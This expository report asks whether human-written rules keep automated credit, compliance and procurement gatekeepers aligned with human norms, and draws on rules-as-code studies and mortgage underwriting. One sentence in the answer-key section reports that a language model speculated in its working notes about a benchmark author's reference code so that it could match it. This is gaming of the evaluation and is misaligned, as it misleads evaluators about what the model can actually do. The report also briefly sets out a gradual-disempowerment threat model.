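# Whether human-written rules keep automated gatekeepers tied to human norms

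## The question and the two answers to it

An automated gatekeeper is software that decides, or largely determines, who gets a loan, an account, a clearance or a contract. Banks use it to screen credit applications, compliance departments to screen payments and new customers, and public buyers to screen bids. People still write the rules it applies, whether in a legislature, a regulatory agency, a bank's credit committee or a city's procurement office. The dispute is over whether writing the rules is enough to keep the decisions in line with what those people wanted.

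The software decides more in some cases than in others, as three invented but ordinary examples show. A nurse applies online for a loan of 8,000 euros. The bank's software fetches her credit record, estimates the probability that she will default and compares the estimate with a cut-off. Within seconds it approves the loan, refuses it or offers it at a higher interest rate, and no employee has read her application.

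An importer of machine parts pays a supplier whose name resembles one on a sanctions list. Screening software scores the resemblance, holds the payment because the score is above a threshold, and alerts an analyst, who decides whether to release it. The software therefore determines which payments an analyst reviews, and a payment that scores just under the threshold goes through without review.

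A small firm bids for a contract to clean a city's schools. The procurement platform checks that the firm has submitted its certificates and accounts, rejects the bid if the firm's turnover is below the minimum, and converts the price into points by a formula. Officials then score the quality of the remaining bids and sign the award. The software does the least in this case, although it alone decides the outcome for a firm that fails the turnover check.

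### Norms, rules and working criteria

Each of these decisions has a norm behind it, which is the standard that accountable people meant the decision to meet. Accountable people are those who must answer for the result to a board, a court, a regulator or voters. For the nurse's loan, the norm might be to lend only to people likely to repay and not to discriminate. The written rule is the text that lays down the norm, such as a statute, a regulation, a bank policy or the conditions of a tender. The working criteria are what the system's decisions actually depend on, which may differ from the written rule. For example, a credit policy may refer to "ability to repay" while the score depends largely on how long applicants have held their current job. This can happen without anyone breaking the rule, because the program has to compute something and job tenure is one of many measures it could use.

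Suppose that in March the bank would have lent to the nurse, who has been in her job for eight months, and that in April it refuses an identical applicant. The written credit policy is the same in both months. Perhaps the credit committee met in between, looked at a run of defaults among people new to their jobs, and voted to count short tenure more heavily. That is an authorised change, meaning one that an accountable person or body decided on. Or perhaps the bank refitted its model on newer loans, as it does every quarter, and the weight on job tenure rose without anyone choosing or examining it. That is drift, a change in the working criteria that no accountable person decided on. Neither the applicant nor anyone who reads only the policy can tell which happened. Drift is not necessarily worse, since the committee may have panicked over a handful of bad loans and the refitted model may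 predict better. But if the April applicant complains after drift, no one at the bank can give her the reason for the change, because no one had a reason for making it.

Someone could approve the quarterly refitting in advance. In a footnote to *Regulating by Robot*, a study of machine learning in US federal agencies, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) considered a version of this problem, in which an algorithm produces the content of a regulation, such as a safety standard. If the regulation states the particular standard, they argued, even running the same algorithm on new data and getting a different answer would require a new rulemaking, with public notice and comment. An agency could avoid this by showing good cause, which they expected agencies to manage often, since machine learning is most useful where conditions change fast. If the regulation instead says that an algorithm will run continuously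 and set the standard, each update would probably need no new procedure, though such a rule might not satisfy the duty to give reasons. Cuéllar and Huq, in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, describe the same kind of arrangement, in which people formulate the goal by hand and a system constantly recalibrates how to reach it.

Under the definition above, a change in a model's criteria is drift unless someone accountable reviews and accepts it. This applies even to later updates made under such a rule, though a lawyer might call them all authorised. An official who approves a schedule of retraining (fitting a model again on newer data) has chosen a procedure without knowing what criteria it will produce next year.

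### Why organisations bend to gatekeepers

A bad criterion in one bank's model can affect more than the applicants the bank turns away, because organisations reshape themselves to suit whoever grants money and permission. In 1977 the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued that firms, schools and hospitals adopt departments, procedures and even vocabulary because the world around them regards these as proper, whether or not the work improves. An organisation with the approved structures gets loans, donations and investments more easily, and one without them is more vulnerable to charges of negligence. One of their examples is econometric analysis, which helps make a company's plans look sound to investors and to customers such as the Defense Department even if nobody reads, understands or believes it.

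DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as they try to change. They described three processes: coercive (pressure from bodies on which an organisation depends), mimetic (copying others when it is unclear what works) and normative (shared professional training and standards). A gatekeeper applies coercive pressure directly. If the city's platform awards points for a certificate, cleaning firms will get the certificate, and once consultants learn what passes, firms that have never lost a bid will get it too. The practices a gatekeeper rewards therefore spread, and after it has drifted for a while, these can include practices nobody decided to reward.

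However, an organisation under pressure to conform often keeps the approved structure on display while letting its daily practice diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Inspection becomes a formality, and figures on actual results are missing. The certificate may therefore spread among the cleaning firms without producing clean floors. The idea applies to gatekeepers as well as applicants, since a bank can keep a credit policy that satisfies its supervisor while basing its decisions on something else. Both articles are theoretical and neither concerns software, so they give a reason to expect the spread but don't estimate its size.

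### The argument that the rules hold

The case for confidence has four premises:

1. Accountable people write the rule.
2. The system applies the rule that they wrote.
3. When its decisions depart from the rule, someone notices.
4. Someone with the power to do so corrects the departures that come to light.

If all four are true, the working criteria cannot stray far from the rule, or for long. (That the rule expresses the norm well enough is a further assumption, and not a trivial one.)

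Coglianese and Lehr come closest to making the whole argument. They wrote that algorithms "do not set their own objective functions", meaning the quantities they work to maximise or minimise. Officials choose those, and can also reject the system's output, change its specification or switch it off. An inspector who uses a thermometer to decide how cold to store fish has not handed her authority to the thermometer, and in their view a learning algorithm is legally much the same. They also found an advantage over delegation to private firms. Courts distrust that kind of delegation because firms have interests of their own, whereas an algorithm optimises only what the people deploying it specify.

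Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, added that an agency running a national programme through thousands of officials suffers "slippage and shirking", which software can prevent if it stays within the limits of the statute. Automation may also improve the rules themselves, because a learning algorithm needs a goal in precise mathematical terms, which puts pressure on legislators to say what they want.

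These are strong answers to a legal question, chiefly whether American public law can accommodate such systems. They are weaker on whether the criteria stay the same. The power to switch a system off may satisfy a court, but it is little guide to how often anyone will see a reason to use it. Coglianese and Lehr conceded that when decisions are made quickly, officials may be unable to monitor the output as it appears and may have to step in afterwards. The comparison with private firms holds only while authorised officials specify the system, and a bank that rents its scoring model from an outside vendor has let a private interest back in. The comparison with a thermometer is somewhat too generous to the algorithm, because everybody agrees on what a thermometer should read in melting ice, but there is no agreed value for the nurse's creditworthiness on the day she applies.

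The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize noticing and correcting errors. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives little support to having a person approve every decision, because either the person ends up approving decisions without checking them or the firm loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a human when the system departs from its expected behaviour, and circuit breakers that halt it past a set threshold. They expect most enforcement to come from market forces, since badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth running, and they want regulation to reinforce those forces.

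The market part of this looks doubtful for gatekeepers, for reasons the Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself gives. It argues that companies cut corners on safety when they can push the costs onto others and when customers cannot judge the product. A lender that wrongly refuses the nurse loses some interest, while she goes without the loan and cannot find out that the refusal was a mistake. That leaves audits, monitoring and regulators as the main checks on gatekeepers.

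### The argument that they do not

Opponents mostly grant that people write the rules, although Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that steering AI by law becomes circular once AI helps to make the law. They object that the written rules settle too little. "Likely to repay" leaves open how likely, over what period and on what evidence, so the system applies the rule together with whatever patterns the bank's past loans contain, which is more than premise 2 allows. Against premise 3, they object that vendors hide the result, so the bank may be unable to see what its own decisions depend on, and that human reviewers stop looking after enough routine cases. People then cannot make the corrections that premise 4 relies on, because they have not noticed the departures.

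Some of these denials matter more than others. Loan officers were filling in vague rules long before software did, so vague wording shows only that the criteria can change. An optimist could also concede much of premise 2 and still be right, provided that someone reliably catches the errors. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone notices them, and on that point the optimists have made some awkward concessions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the rubber stamp. Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argued in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that an account of an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning can satisfy the law's demand for transparency. That account could be the same before and after the refitting that led to the April applicant being denied her loan.

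A different objection comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without machines suddenly seizing power. On its account, institutions serve human wants partly because of explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they cannot run without people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Officials use their own judgement in applying the law, police and soldiers can refuse an order, and even a totalitarian government has to staff its security services. Having people at every level keeps institutions "at least somewhat tethered to human needs and values". As evidence that this tie depends on institutions needing people, the paper points to rentier states, which rely more on oil or similar revenue than on taxes and can be less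 responsive to their citizens.

On this argument, replacing the people with AI weakens the tie to human norms even though the formal institutions remain. Politicians still nominally decide and oversight boards still meet, but the decisions may have become too complex for them to review, or reviewable only with the help of more AI. Competition also discourages companies from keeping strict human oversight, because those that do fall behind competitors that don't.

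If this is right, premise 1 protects much less than it seems to. The credit policy was only part of what tied the bank to its norm. Another part was the loan officer, who could see that a rule about job tenure made no sense for a nurse who had moved from one hospital to another. Automation keeps the policy but removes the officer. Coglianese would describe the same officer as one more place where the programme goes wrong. Some officers make exceptions for people like the nurse, and others use their discretion against applicants whose accents they dislike. Which kind was more common is a question of fact, and the evidence Kulveit and colleagues bring, such as the history of oil states, does little to answer it.

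A written rule is coded into a program, then passes through models that learn from data, and through each retraining, before it shapes a decision. Corrections pass back through vendors, reviewers, applicants, courts and supervisors to the people who write and revise the rule. This report takes these steps in order, examines what keeps the criteria the system actually applies in place or lets them shift at each one, and uses the findings to identify the conditions that separate the two outcomes.

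## How a written rule becomes a program

The platform that screens the cleaning firm's bid rejects any bidder whose turnover is below the minimum in the tender conditions. The conditions do not cover a firm whose latest accounts are fourteen months old, one whose subsidiary does half of its work, or one that opened in September and has only four months of sales. The program still has to return an answer for every bidder, so the programmer fills the gaps with rules that nobody in the procurement office wrote.

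Encoding, the translation of a written rule into a program, is a kind of interpretation. A clerk interprets a rule with a particular bid on the desk and can ask a colleague when the result looks absurd, but a programmer interprets it once, in advance, for every future bidder. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that the people who design algorithms for automated policing likewise have to settle every question of context before the first case arrives.

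The system applies the programmer's additions as well as the rule that accountable people wrote, although the case for confidence depends on it applying only the rule. The move from clerks to software is an authorised change if the procurement office reads the additions and accepts them. If nobody outside the IT department knows about them, the working criteria have already drifted when the platform goes live, before any retraining.

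### What the programmer has to settle

The programmer needs the text that applied on the date of the decision, which is often not the newest one. In the United States, for example, the document that sets many of the income tax amounts for a given year comes out the autumn before. A program that looks up the latest document published before a date in December will therefore apply next year's amounts to this year's income. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, found that using the previous year's law changed the tax by 1% or more in half of the synthetic American tax returns tested.

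The words of the text then need exact meanings. In an Australian study that Bae cites, legally trained people who encoded the country's Copyright Act produced diverging programs unless they had first agreed on the key terms. In another study, the researcher ran competing readings of Italy's electoral law on the data from 2022, and which deputies were elected depended on the reading.

Even a numerical threshold needs interpretation before it can become a program. Any program can compare two numbers, but someone has to decide what the numbers measure, how often to measure them, whether to tolerate a small excess, and which exception takes precedence when two apply.

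The last step is testing, in which someone runs the program on cases with known answers. If the programmer supplies those answers, a perfect score shows only that the program does what the programmer meant it to do.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit should be one of the easiest rules to encode. Lisa Shay and three colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the readings and the route's speed limits. Each programmer worked alone to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US Military Academy and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

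The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that the number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The sensor took readings continuously, so a minute of driving slightly too fast could produce a long run of readings above the limit. Traffic law developed around police officers who stop a car once, so there had been no need to specify whether such a run is one offence or many. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin. Officers usually do, and the data gave a good reason to, because the car crept over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly at it.

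Part of this spread came from the assignment. The researchers told some students to implement the letter of the law, while others worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. Students without legal training may also vary more than professionals would. Still, the students seem to have noticed that something had gone wrong. When the researchers asked whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she would agree only if she could write in an exemption for herself. Their answers appear in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the meeting where the researchers presented the work.

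Shay and her colleagues warned against leaving such coding to outside contractors. Small details changed the results so much that they thought someone with rule-making authority should decide them. They also recommended a written specification and rigorous testing. In practice, the people who decide these details often lack that authority. At the same meeting, the law professor Harry Surden pointed out that the tax program TurboTax contains many judgement calls, which the American tax agency accepts more or less without question.

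Code may also depart from a clear rule on purpose. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the automated system that calls balls and strikes, found a deliberate gap between a seemingly well-defined rule and the technology that enforces it. A sports league has the authority to choose such a gap. The problem with the speeding tickets is that the 52 people who made similar choices had no authority over traffic law.

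### A bankruptcy statute, with and without lawyers

Writers on legal software often propose two remedies: encoding only clear, determinate laws, and putting a legal expert on the team. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) pointed out that hardly anyone had tested either. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code with both determinate and indeterminate parts, and asked each team to build a tool where laypeople enter the facts of their situation and learn how the law applies to them. Five teams were single computer scientists, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers captured the whole process, including more than a hundred hours of screen recordings and conversation.

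Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, even when the team included a legal expert. They typically presented the law as stricter than it is. The computer scientists tended to deduce answers from the statute as if it were a closed set of rules, while the law students weighed context and purpose, and the pairs had no good way of combining the two approaches. Nobody recognised the errors in their own tool, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in theirs.

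It matters whether a gatekeeper's errors are too lenient or too strict. A bank investigates the defaults that result from wrongly lenient lending, but wrongful refusals don't appear in its accounts.

These were small teams of students working on a single statute, without the separate testing department that a large bank has, so the experiment gives no error rate for professional software. Escher and colleagues reply that many real tools also come out of short projects staffed by people with no training in the other discipline. They also cite earlier research which found that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids, a concern for any public buyer who chooses the lowest bid.

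Working systems have long contained errors of this kind. In the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled public assistance, people applying for food aid were asked whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues report that the word appears in no legal text or supplementary administrative material. The law professor Danielle Citron discussed the Colorado system in *Technological Due Process* (2008) and treated such mistranslations as new rules that programmers had made without the required rulemaking procedure. Because the question was in the software, it went to applicants across the state, whereas a caseworker who invented it could have embarrassed only the applicants in one office.

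### The Korean small-business rule

Bae's main case concerns small or medium enterprise (SME) status in South Korea, which gatekeepers use directly. SMEs get tax, finance and procurement benefits, so a bank pricing a loan or an agency awarding a subsidy has to know whether a firm qualified on a given date.

The basic test for a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) looks mechanical, but a programmer needs at least five provisions from four layers of text to determine whether a company was an SME in March 2017. The layers are the act, the decree that implements it, the decree's annexes, and the addenda, which are transitional articles at the end of each amendment. Since 2015, a firm has qualified if its average revenue over three years is below a ceiling for its industry, its total assets are below 500 billion won, and it is sufficiently independent of larger companies. A firm that outgrows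 the limits keeps the status for a three-year grace period, which it can use only once.

A 2014 addendum let firms that had been SMEs under the old rules, which counted employees and capital, remain SMEs until 31 March 2018 even if they exceeded the new ceilings. This exception isn't in the main text of the act. The official consolidated version of the decree includes every past addendum at the end, so the 2014 one is still there years after it lapsed. Ignoring the addenda will make a program wrongly exclude firms in 2016, but treating them all as still in force may make it wrongly admit firms in 2020.

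Bae wrote the rule as a program by hand and compared its answers with the status listed companies reported in their annual reports. The comparison covers 10,901 firm-years (one firm in one year) from 1,677 companies for fiscal years 2015 to 2023. The companies reported SME status in 66% of firm-years, so a program that always answered "SME" would have scored 66%. Bae's figures below show how the match improved as the program included more of the law.

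| What the program contained | All years | Fiscal years 2015–2017 | Firms within 20% of their ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ceilings and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% | 73.5% |
| The same, plus the 2014 addendum | 88.9% | 89–90% | 75.7% |
| The same, plus the limit of one grace period | 89.1% | 89–90% | 76.8% |

The addendum mattered most in the three years it was in force, and using the wrong ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to all earlier years, 3.5% of the size decisions changed, but the size test matched the companies' statements about as well as before. An auditor who checked only that the bank's software had the right numbers would have missed the provision that changed more outcomes.

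The program's results still differed from the companies' claims in 1,183 firm-years. Bae examined a sample of 60 and concluded that most of the disagreements came from missing facts rather than misread law. About a third of the sample pointed to the independence requirement, which the program left out, and about a quarter to grace periods that firms had used up before the data begin. Without the independence requirement, the program classified companies in officially designated large business groups as SMEs in 136 firm-years, while the companies themselves claimed that status in 12. A bank using the program would have offered small-business terms to some companies in Korea's conglomerates.

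### A sentence with two readings

The addendum also contains a sentence that Bae could not encode without choosing between two readings. It provides that the firms the addendum protects shall not count as SMEs under the grace period. On a generous reading, this applies only while the protection lasts, so a firm still above the ceilings in April 2018 then starts three years of grace. On a strict reading, such a firm never gets the grace period and loses its SME status at once. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settled the question, and coded the strict reading.

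The two readings give different answers in 189 firm-years across 78 firms. The companies' statements match the strict reading in 130 of these and the generous one in 59. The wording of the reports gives the strict reading a little more support. All six firms that mentioned when their status had ended fit the strict reading, while nearly all the firms that fit the generous one had repeated, word for word, the sentence they used when the protection still applied. A practising lawyer who reviewed the question also favoured the strict reading. However, the split was close until Bae corrected errors in the software that extracted each firm's status from its report, so the result depends on a small number of labels being right.

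The record also changed when the program starts the grace period. The act grants the three years from "the year following the year in which the cause arose", which leaves some doubt about when they begin. The two possible starts gave different answers in 370 firm-years to which the addendum had never applied. The companies' statements matched the earlier start in 280 of them, so Bae adopted it, which raised the overall match from 87.3% to 89.1%.

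After that, the same data could no longer serve as an independent test of the choice. Bae therefore chose the starting point again using half of the firms and checked it on the other half, where the earlier start matched 89.2% of the statements and the later one 86.8%. This guards against a choice that happens to suit a few firms, but it can't detect a mistake that most Korean companies share.

### Whose answers the program should match

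Suppose a compliance officer misunderstands the grace period, then writes the program and a hundred test cases with expected results. The program passes all hundred tests because the expected results contain the same mistake. An independent record, meaning evidence of the right outcome that comes from neither the system nor the person who encoded the rule, would expose the error.

Bae showed the size of the effect by having language models write programs from different selections of the legal text. Unlike a model that applies a policy case by case, these models write the program once, and the program then makes the decisions. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's own program in 98.9% of firm-years and with the companies' statements in 89.0%. Using Bae's program as the answer key would therefore have made the task look almost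 finished.

The choice of answer key also skews comparisons between programs. Programs that Gemini wrote using Bae's selection of provisions outscored those it wrote without any legal text by 5.0 percentage points when graded against Bae's program, but by only 2.4 points when graded against the companies' statements.

Some of this shrinkage is arithmetic. SME status has only two possible values, so whenever Bae's program is wrong, a program that disagrees with it is right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which Bae's program matches the record, and suppose that one program agrees with Bae's more often than another does, by a margin *d*. In a share *p* of those extra agreements the closer program gains a correct answer, and in the remaining 1 − *p* it loses one. If the extra agreements fall evenly across Bae's right and wrong answers, its lead against the record should be

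*d* × *p* − *d* × (1 − *p*) = *d* × (2*p* − 1).

With *p* at 0.891, the factor is 0.78, so a lead of 5.0 points should shrink to about 3.9, but it shrank to 2.4. The extra agreements therefore fell disproportionately on cases where Bae's program and the record disagree, so some of the apparent improvement in applying the law came from copying Bae's mistakes more closely. Those cases are also harder than average, but the pattern remained when Bae compared cases of similar difficulty. Bae calls this analysis exploratory, and one of the four models tested, GPT-OSS 120B, did not show the pattern.

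When a benchmark's author writes an answer key, an automated programmer can also try to match it. In a comparison case on German hospitals, one model speculated in its working notes about "the benchmark author's reference code" and guessed what it was.

The companies' statements are independent of Bae, but they can be wrong about the law. Each company assesses itself, and the audit of its financial statements does not cover that assessment. The company may misread the rule, copy last year's sentence or use the definition from a different statute. Some of the 11% disagreement may therefore come from the companies' errors, and Bae cannot distinguish these from the program's errors without official certificates.

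A firm that says it is *not* an SME gives stronger evidence than one that says it is, because it loses benefits by saying so. Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation has also held that a firm cannot waive the status, so the statement more likely reflects the firm's view of the law than its preference. Even so, 130 statements out of 189 show only how most of the affected firms applied the sentence, and a court could still decide that they all applied it wrongly. A bank could use the statements to find cases that someone should review, where its software and the firm disagree.

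### The case for rules as code

The obvious reply is that clerks misread addenda too, and leave much less to examine. Supporters of "rules as code", the practice of publishing legal rules in executable form, argue that people can read a coded rule, keep every version of it and test it. Bae's study is good evidence for them. Bae removed one provision from a program, ran the program on thousands of cases and counted the decisions that changed, a test nobody could run on an office full of clerks.

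Version histories also help with the nurse's loan. If the bank's lending rule were ordinary code, the history would show which line changed between March and April, who changed it, and whether the credit committee had approved the change.

Legal code is harder for lawyers to read than supporters sometimes suggest. Merigoux and colleagues developed Catala, a programming language for statutes, and in *Catala* (2021) they tested whether lawyers could follow a program written in it after a two-hour course. They planted a bug in the code. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the program did exactly what the law says, and two of them spotted the bug. The developers found this very encouraging after so little training, and many of the other participants, French lawyers reading American tax law, had declined to certify anything. But five of the seven were willing to certify a faulty program,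 so a lawyer's approval is weak protection unless someone also tests the code.

Testing has a better record. According to Bae's survey of earlier work, the Catala team's program for French family benefits matched the official simulator, and the work exposed a rule that another coded version of the law, OpenFisca, had left out. Mlang, a project to rebuild France's income tax calculation, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018 in a private set of tests that lawyers had written for the tax administration. These tests are far better than a programmer's own because they come from outside the programming team and from the body that applies the law. But they contain the administration's reading of the tax code, so a perfect score can't settle a taxpayer's dispute over that reading.

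The French work also made the programs easier to compare with the law. Grimmelmann's *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code that follows the statute section by section and clause by clause. M++ also lends itself to proofs, which can establish that a program meets a formal specification. But a person has to write that specification from the statute first, and may misread the statute.

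Tests don't reveal some interpretive choices, because two teams can make the same unexamined assumption and write programs that give the same output in every test case. When the Catala researchers encoded French housing benefits, they found a number of small interpretive decisions through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs.

The French projects are a fair answer to the speeding-ticket experiment, but they had unusual advantages. Tax and benefit law is mostly formulas, the state already had calculators or lawyer-written tests to check against, and specialists did the coding. A mid-sized bank encoding its own credit policy has no official simulator, so it would have to build an independent record, for instance by having experienced officers decide a sample of old applications without seeing the program's answers.

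Some rules are hard to encode however good the tools are. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal system that works at machine speed, cites Australian commentators who say that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that a provision calling for judgement needs a human decision-maker. Bae's German comparison gives an example. German rules set a minimum number of certain procedures that a hospital site must perform to stay entitled to offer them, but entitlement also depends on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about the site. Over four years of decisions, the share of sites below the minimum that were still entitled rose from 34% to 64%, a change that a fixed threshold could not have produced.

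The credit policy at the nurse's bank depends on a similar phrase, "ability to repay." A programmer can't turn that phrase into a condition by reading it more carefully, so the bank uses a model to estimate ability to repay from past loans.

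## What learned scoring models decide when the rule is silent

### How a bank builds a score

To estimate ability to repay, analysts at the nurse's bank first choose what to predict. They might count a borrower as defaulting if she falls 90 days behind on her payments within two years. For each past loan, they collect whether the borrower defaulted and what the bank knew on the day she applied, such as her income, debts, late payments and time in her current job. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights on these facts that best reproduce the defaults. Finally, the analysts test the model on past loans they held back, because a model can match the loans used to fit it and still predict badly on others.

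In logistic regression, a method lenders have used for decades, the model adds up the weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, *b*₀ is a starting value, each other *b* is the weight on the matching fact, and *p* is the estimated probability of default. Suppose everything on the nurse's application except her job tenure brings *z* to −3.0, which is a 4.7% chance of default. If the model adds 0.9 for anyone who has been in a job for less than a year, *z* rises to −2.1 and the probability to 10.9%. If it adds 0.7 instead, the probability is 9.1%. A bank that refuses everyone above 10% would reject her under the first weight but not the second. Newer methods replace the sum with hundreds of branching rules, but they still produce a number that the bank compares with a cut-off.

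Banks often set the cut-off by calculating profit. If the bank earns 600 euros when the nurse repays and loses 5,400 when she defaults, it breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 600 = *p* × 5,400, so *p* is 10%. That calculation leaves out the harm to the nurse if she is wrongly refused. A credit committee that wanted to count that harm could choose a higher cut-off, and its members could debate the choice without knowing any statistics.

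### Two models that obey one policy

Accountable people can decide what the model predicts, which inputs it may use, where the cut-off falls and any hard limits, such as a ban on lending more than half an applicant's annual income. The weights, which determine how applicants rank, come from the data. Analysts can influence the weights by choosing which years of loans to use or by requiring, for example, that longer job tenure never counts against an applicant, but usually nobody chooses the exact values.

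A bank can follow the same lending policy with either of two models but refuse different people depending on which it uses. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and we know which of them would default if the bank lent to everyone. Under its policy, the bank refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 10%, and it may use job tenure and credit card balances to make the estimate. Model A uses only tenure, and model B uses only card balances.

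| Time in job | Card balances | Applicants | Would default | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a year | Low | 700 | 21 | Approves | Approves |
| Under a year | Low | 100 | 9 | Refuses | Approves |
| Over a year | High | 100 | 9 | Approves | Refuses |
| Under a year | High | 100 | 30 | Refuses | Refuses |

Of the 200 applicants with short tenure, 39 would default, so model A gives each of the 200 a 19.5% probability of default. It gives each of the other 800 a 3.75% probability. Model B uses card balances instead, and gives 19.5% to applicants with high balances and 3.75% to those with low ones. Each model refuses 200 people and approves 30 of the 69 who would default, and the bank's losses would be the same with either. Neither model uses a forbidden input. But their decisions differ for 200 people, including the nurse, whom model A refuses because she has been in her job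 for only eight months and model B approves because her card balances are low.

The bank could resolve the dispute by using both inputs, since it would then estimate a 9% risk for each of the disputed groups and approve both. This works because there are only four combinations of inputs, and 1,000 borrowers are enough to count the defaults in each. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so a model has to estimate the risk for most of them from borrowers with similar inputs. Reasonable methods of doing this can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual borrowers.

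The bank could fit several such models and choose among them using criteria relevant to its policy, such as refusing fewer people who have just started a job. If it keeps the first model that performs well, it still settles the nurse's case, but without anyone having considered the alternative.

### Fannie Mae drops a written minimum

In November 2025 Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders and guarantees them to investors, replaced a written number with its own model's assessment. Lenders submit applications to its Desktop Underwriter (DU) software, which recommends whether a loan qualifies for sale to Fannie Mae. DU is the most commonly used system of its kind, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). The lender makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation.

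Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) used to require a credit score of at least 620, or an average of at least 620 when several people borrowed together. For new applications from 16 November, Fannie Mae replaced this with "a minimum credit risk standard" based on DU's own evaluation of the borrower's credit factors (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes*, 2025). It added the change to its rules for lenders in *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025).

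Fannie Mae explained in *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* that DU does not use credit scores to assess risk and has relied on the company's own models for over 25 years. The 620 minimum score only determined whether a borrower was assessed at all. Fannie Mae expected removing it to have a "negligible impact" on the number of approvals. Bill Pulte, who heads its regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), also insisted that underwriting standards had not changed. He wrote in a post that appears in MPA's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* that the change was meant to let lenders use two brands of credit score instead of one. Lenders expected a bigger effect. One of them, Jon Overfelt, predicted "a big impact" for people with little credit history in National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*.

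The old minimum also depended on a model. For years Fannie Mae accepted only FICO's Classic score, so the 620 was a point on a scale that another company's software produced. The same number can stand for a different risk on another scale. Fannie Mae and its counterpart Freddie Mac took 20 points off the rival VantageScore 4.0 when they priced loans, until their regulator ended the practice in September 2026 (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2026). A written minimum of 620 for both scores might have admitted different borrowers depending on which one the lender used.

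Accountable people removed the 620 minimum score and decide which facts DU may consider, but they left the weights to the model. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists those facts and usually indicates whether each one helps or hurts the borrower. Being a first-time buyer helps, for instance, and medical debts in collection do not count. A missed payment in the last three months is worse than one from several years ago, but the list does not specify how much worse. Under the old rule, a borrower with a score of 612 never reached the assessment, whether their missed payments were recent or years old. DU can now treat these borrowers differently, and the weights determine how old a missed payment has to be before the borrower passes.

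Anyone could compare a score of 612 with the old minimum of 620, but the applicant can't check whether she meets the new minimum because Fannie Mae gives no figure for it. Changing the 620 also required amending a public guide, whereas the new minimum is part of a system that Fannie Mae regularly updates for market conditions and newer loan performance (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024, *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*). Dropping the 620 was authorised, but it will be drift if a later update moves the internal minimum and nobody accountable looks at who now falls below it.

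The FHFA, which supervises Fannie Mae, reviews DU every quarter for compliance with fair-lending law, according to Bhutta and colleagues, although a review for discrimination need not cover where the minimum should be. The agency also has a formal process for validating credit scores, but its rules define a credit score as one that a third party created, so they don't cover DU's own assessment. Outsiders may be learning more from internal metrics that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac newly released, which Bank of America's analysts think can help predict late payments, as Sinnock (2026) reported in *BofA*. Such figures could show how a model ranks borrowers without showing the reasons for the ranking.

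Most mortgage lenders have to report each applicant's credit score and the software's recommendation to the government. Someone with access to the confidential records should be able to find out whether Fannie Mae or the lenders were right about the effect by counting the borrowers with scores below 620 whom DU now recommends.

### A legal definition that requires adjustment

American law has a definition of a sound scoring system, and it assumes that the system will change. The definition is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reissued as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The regulation covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness "mechanically", in the wording that the online law collection Lexaris carried in September 2026. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically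 sound", a system has to meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its developers designed it to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts low.
3. They developed and validated it by accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

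Under the fourth condition, a model that never changes is potentially at fault. This is sensible, since a weight on job tenure that predicted well when work was plentiful may predict badly in a recession. The official commentary, CFPB (2014), sets no fixed interval for revalidation but suggests checks such as comparing late-payment rates across score bands.

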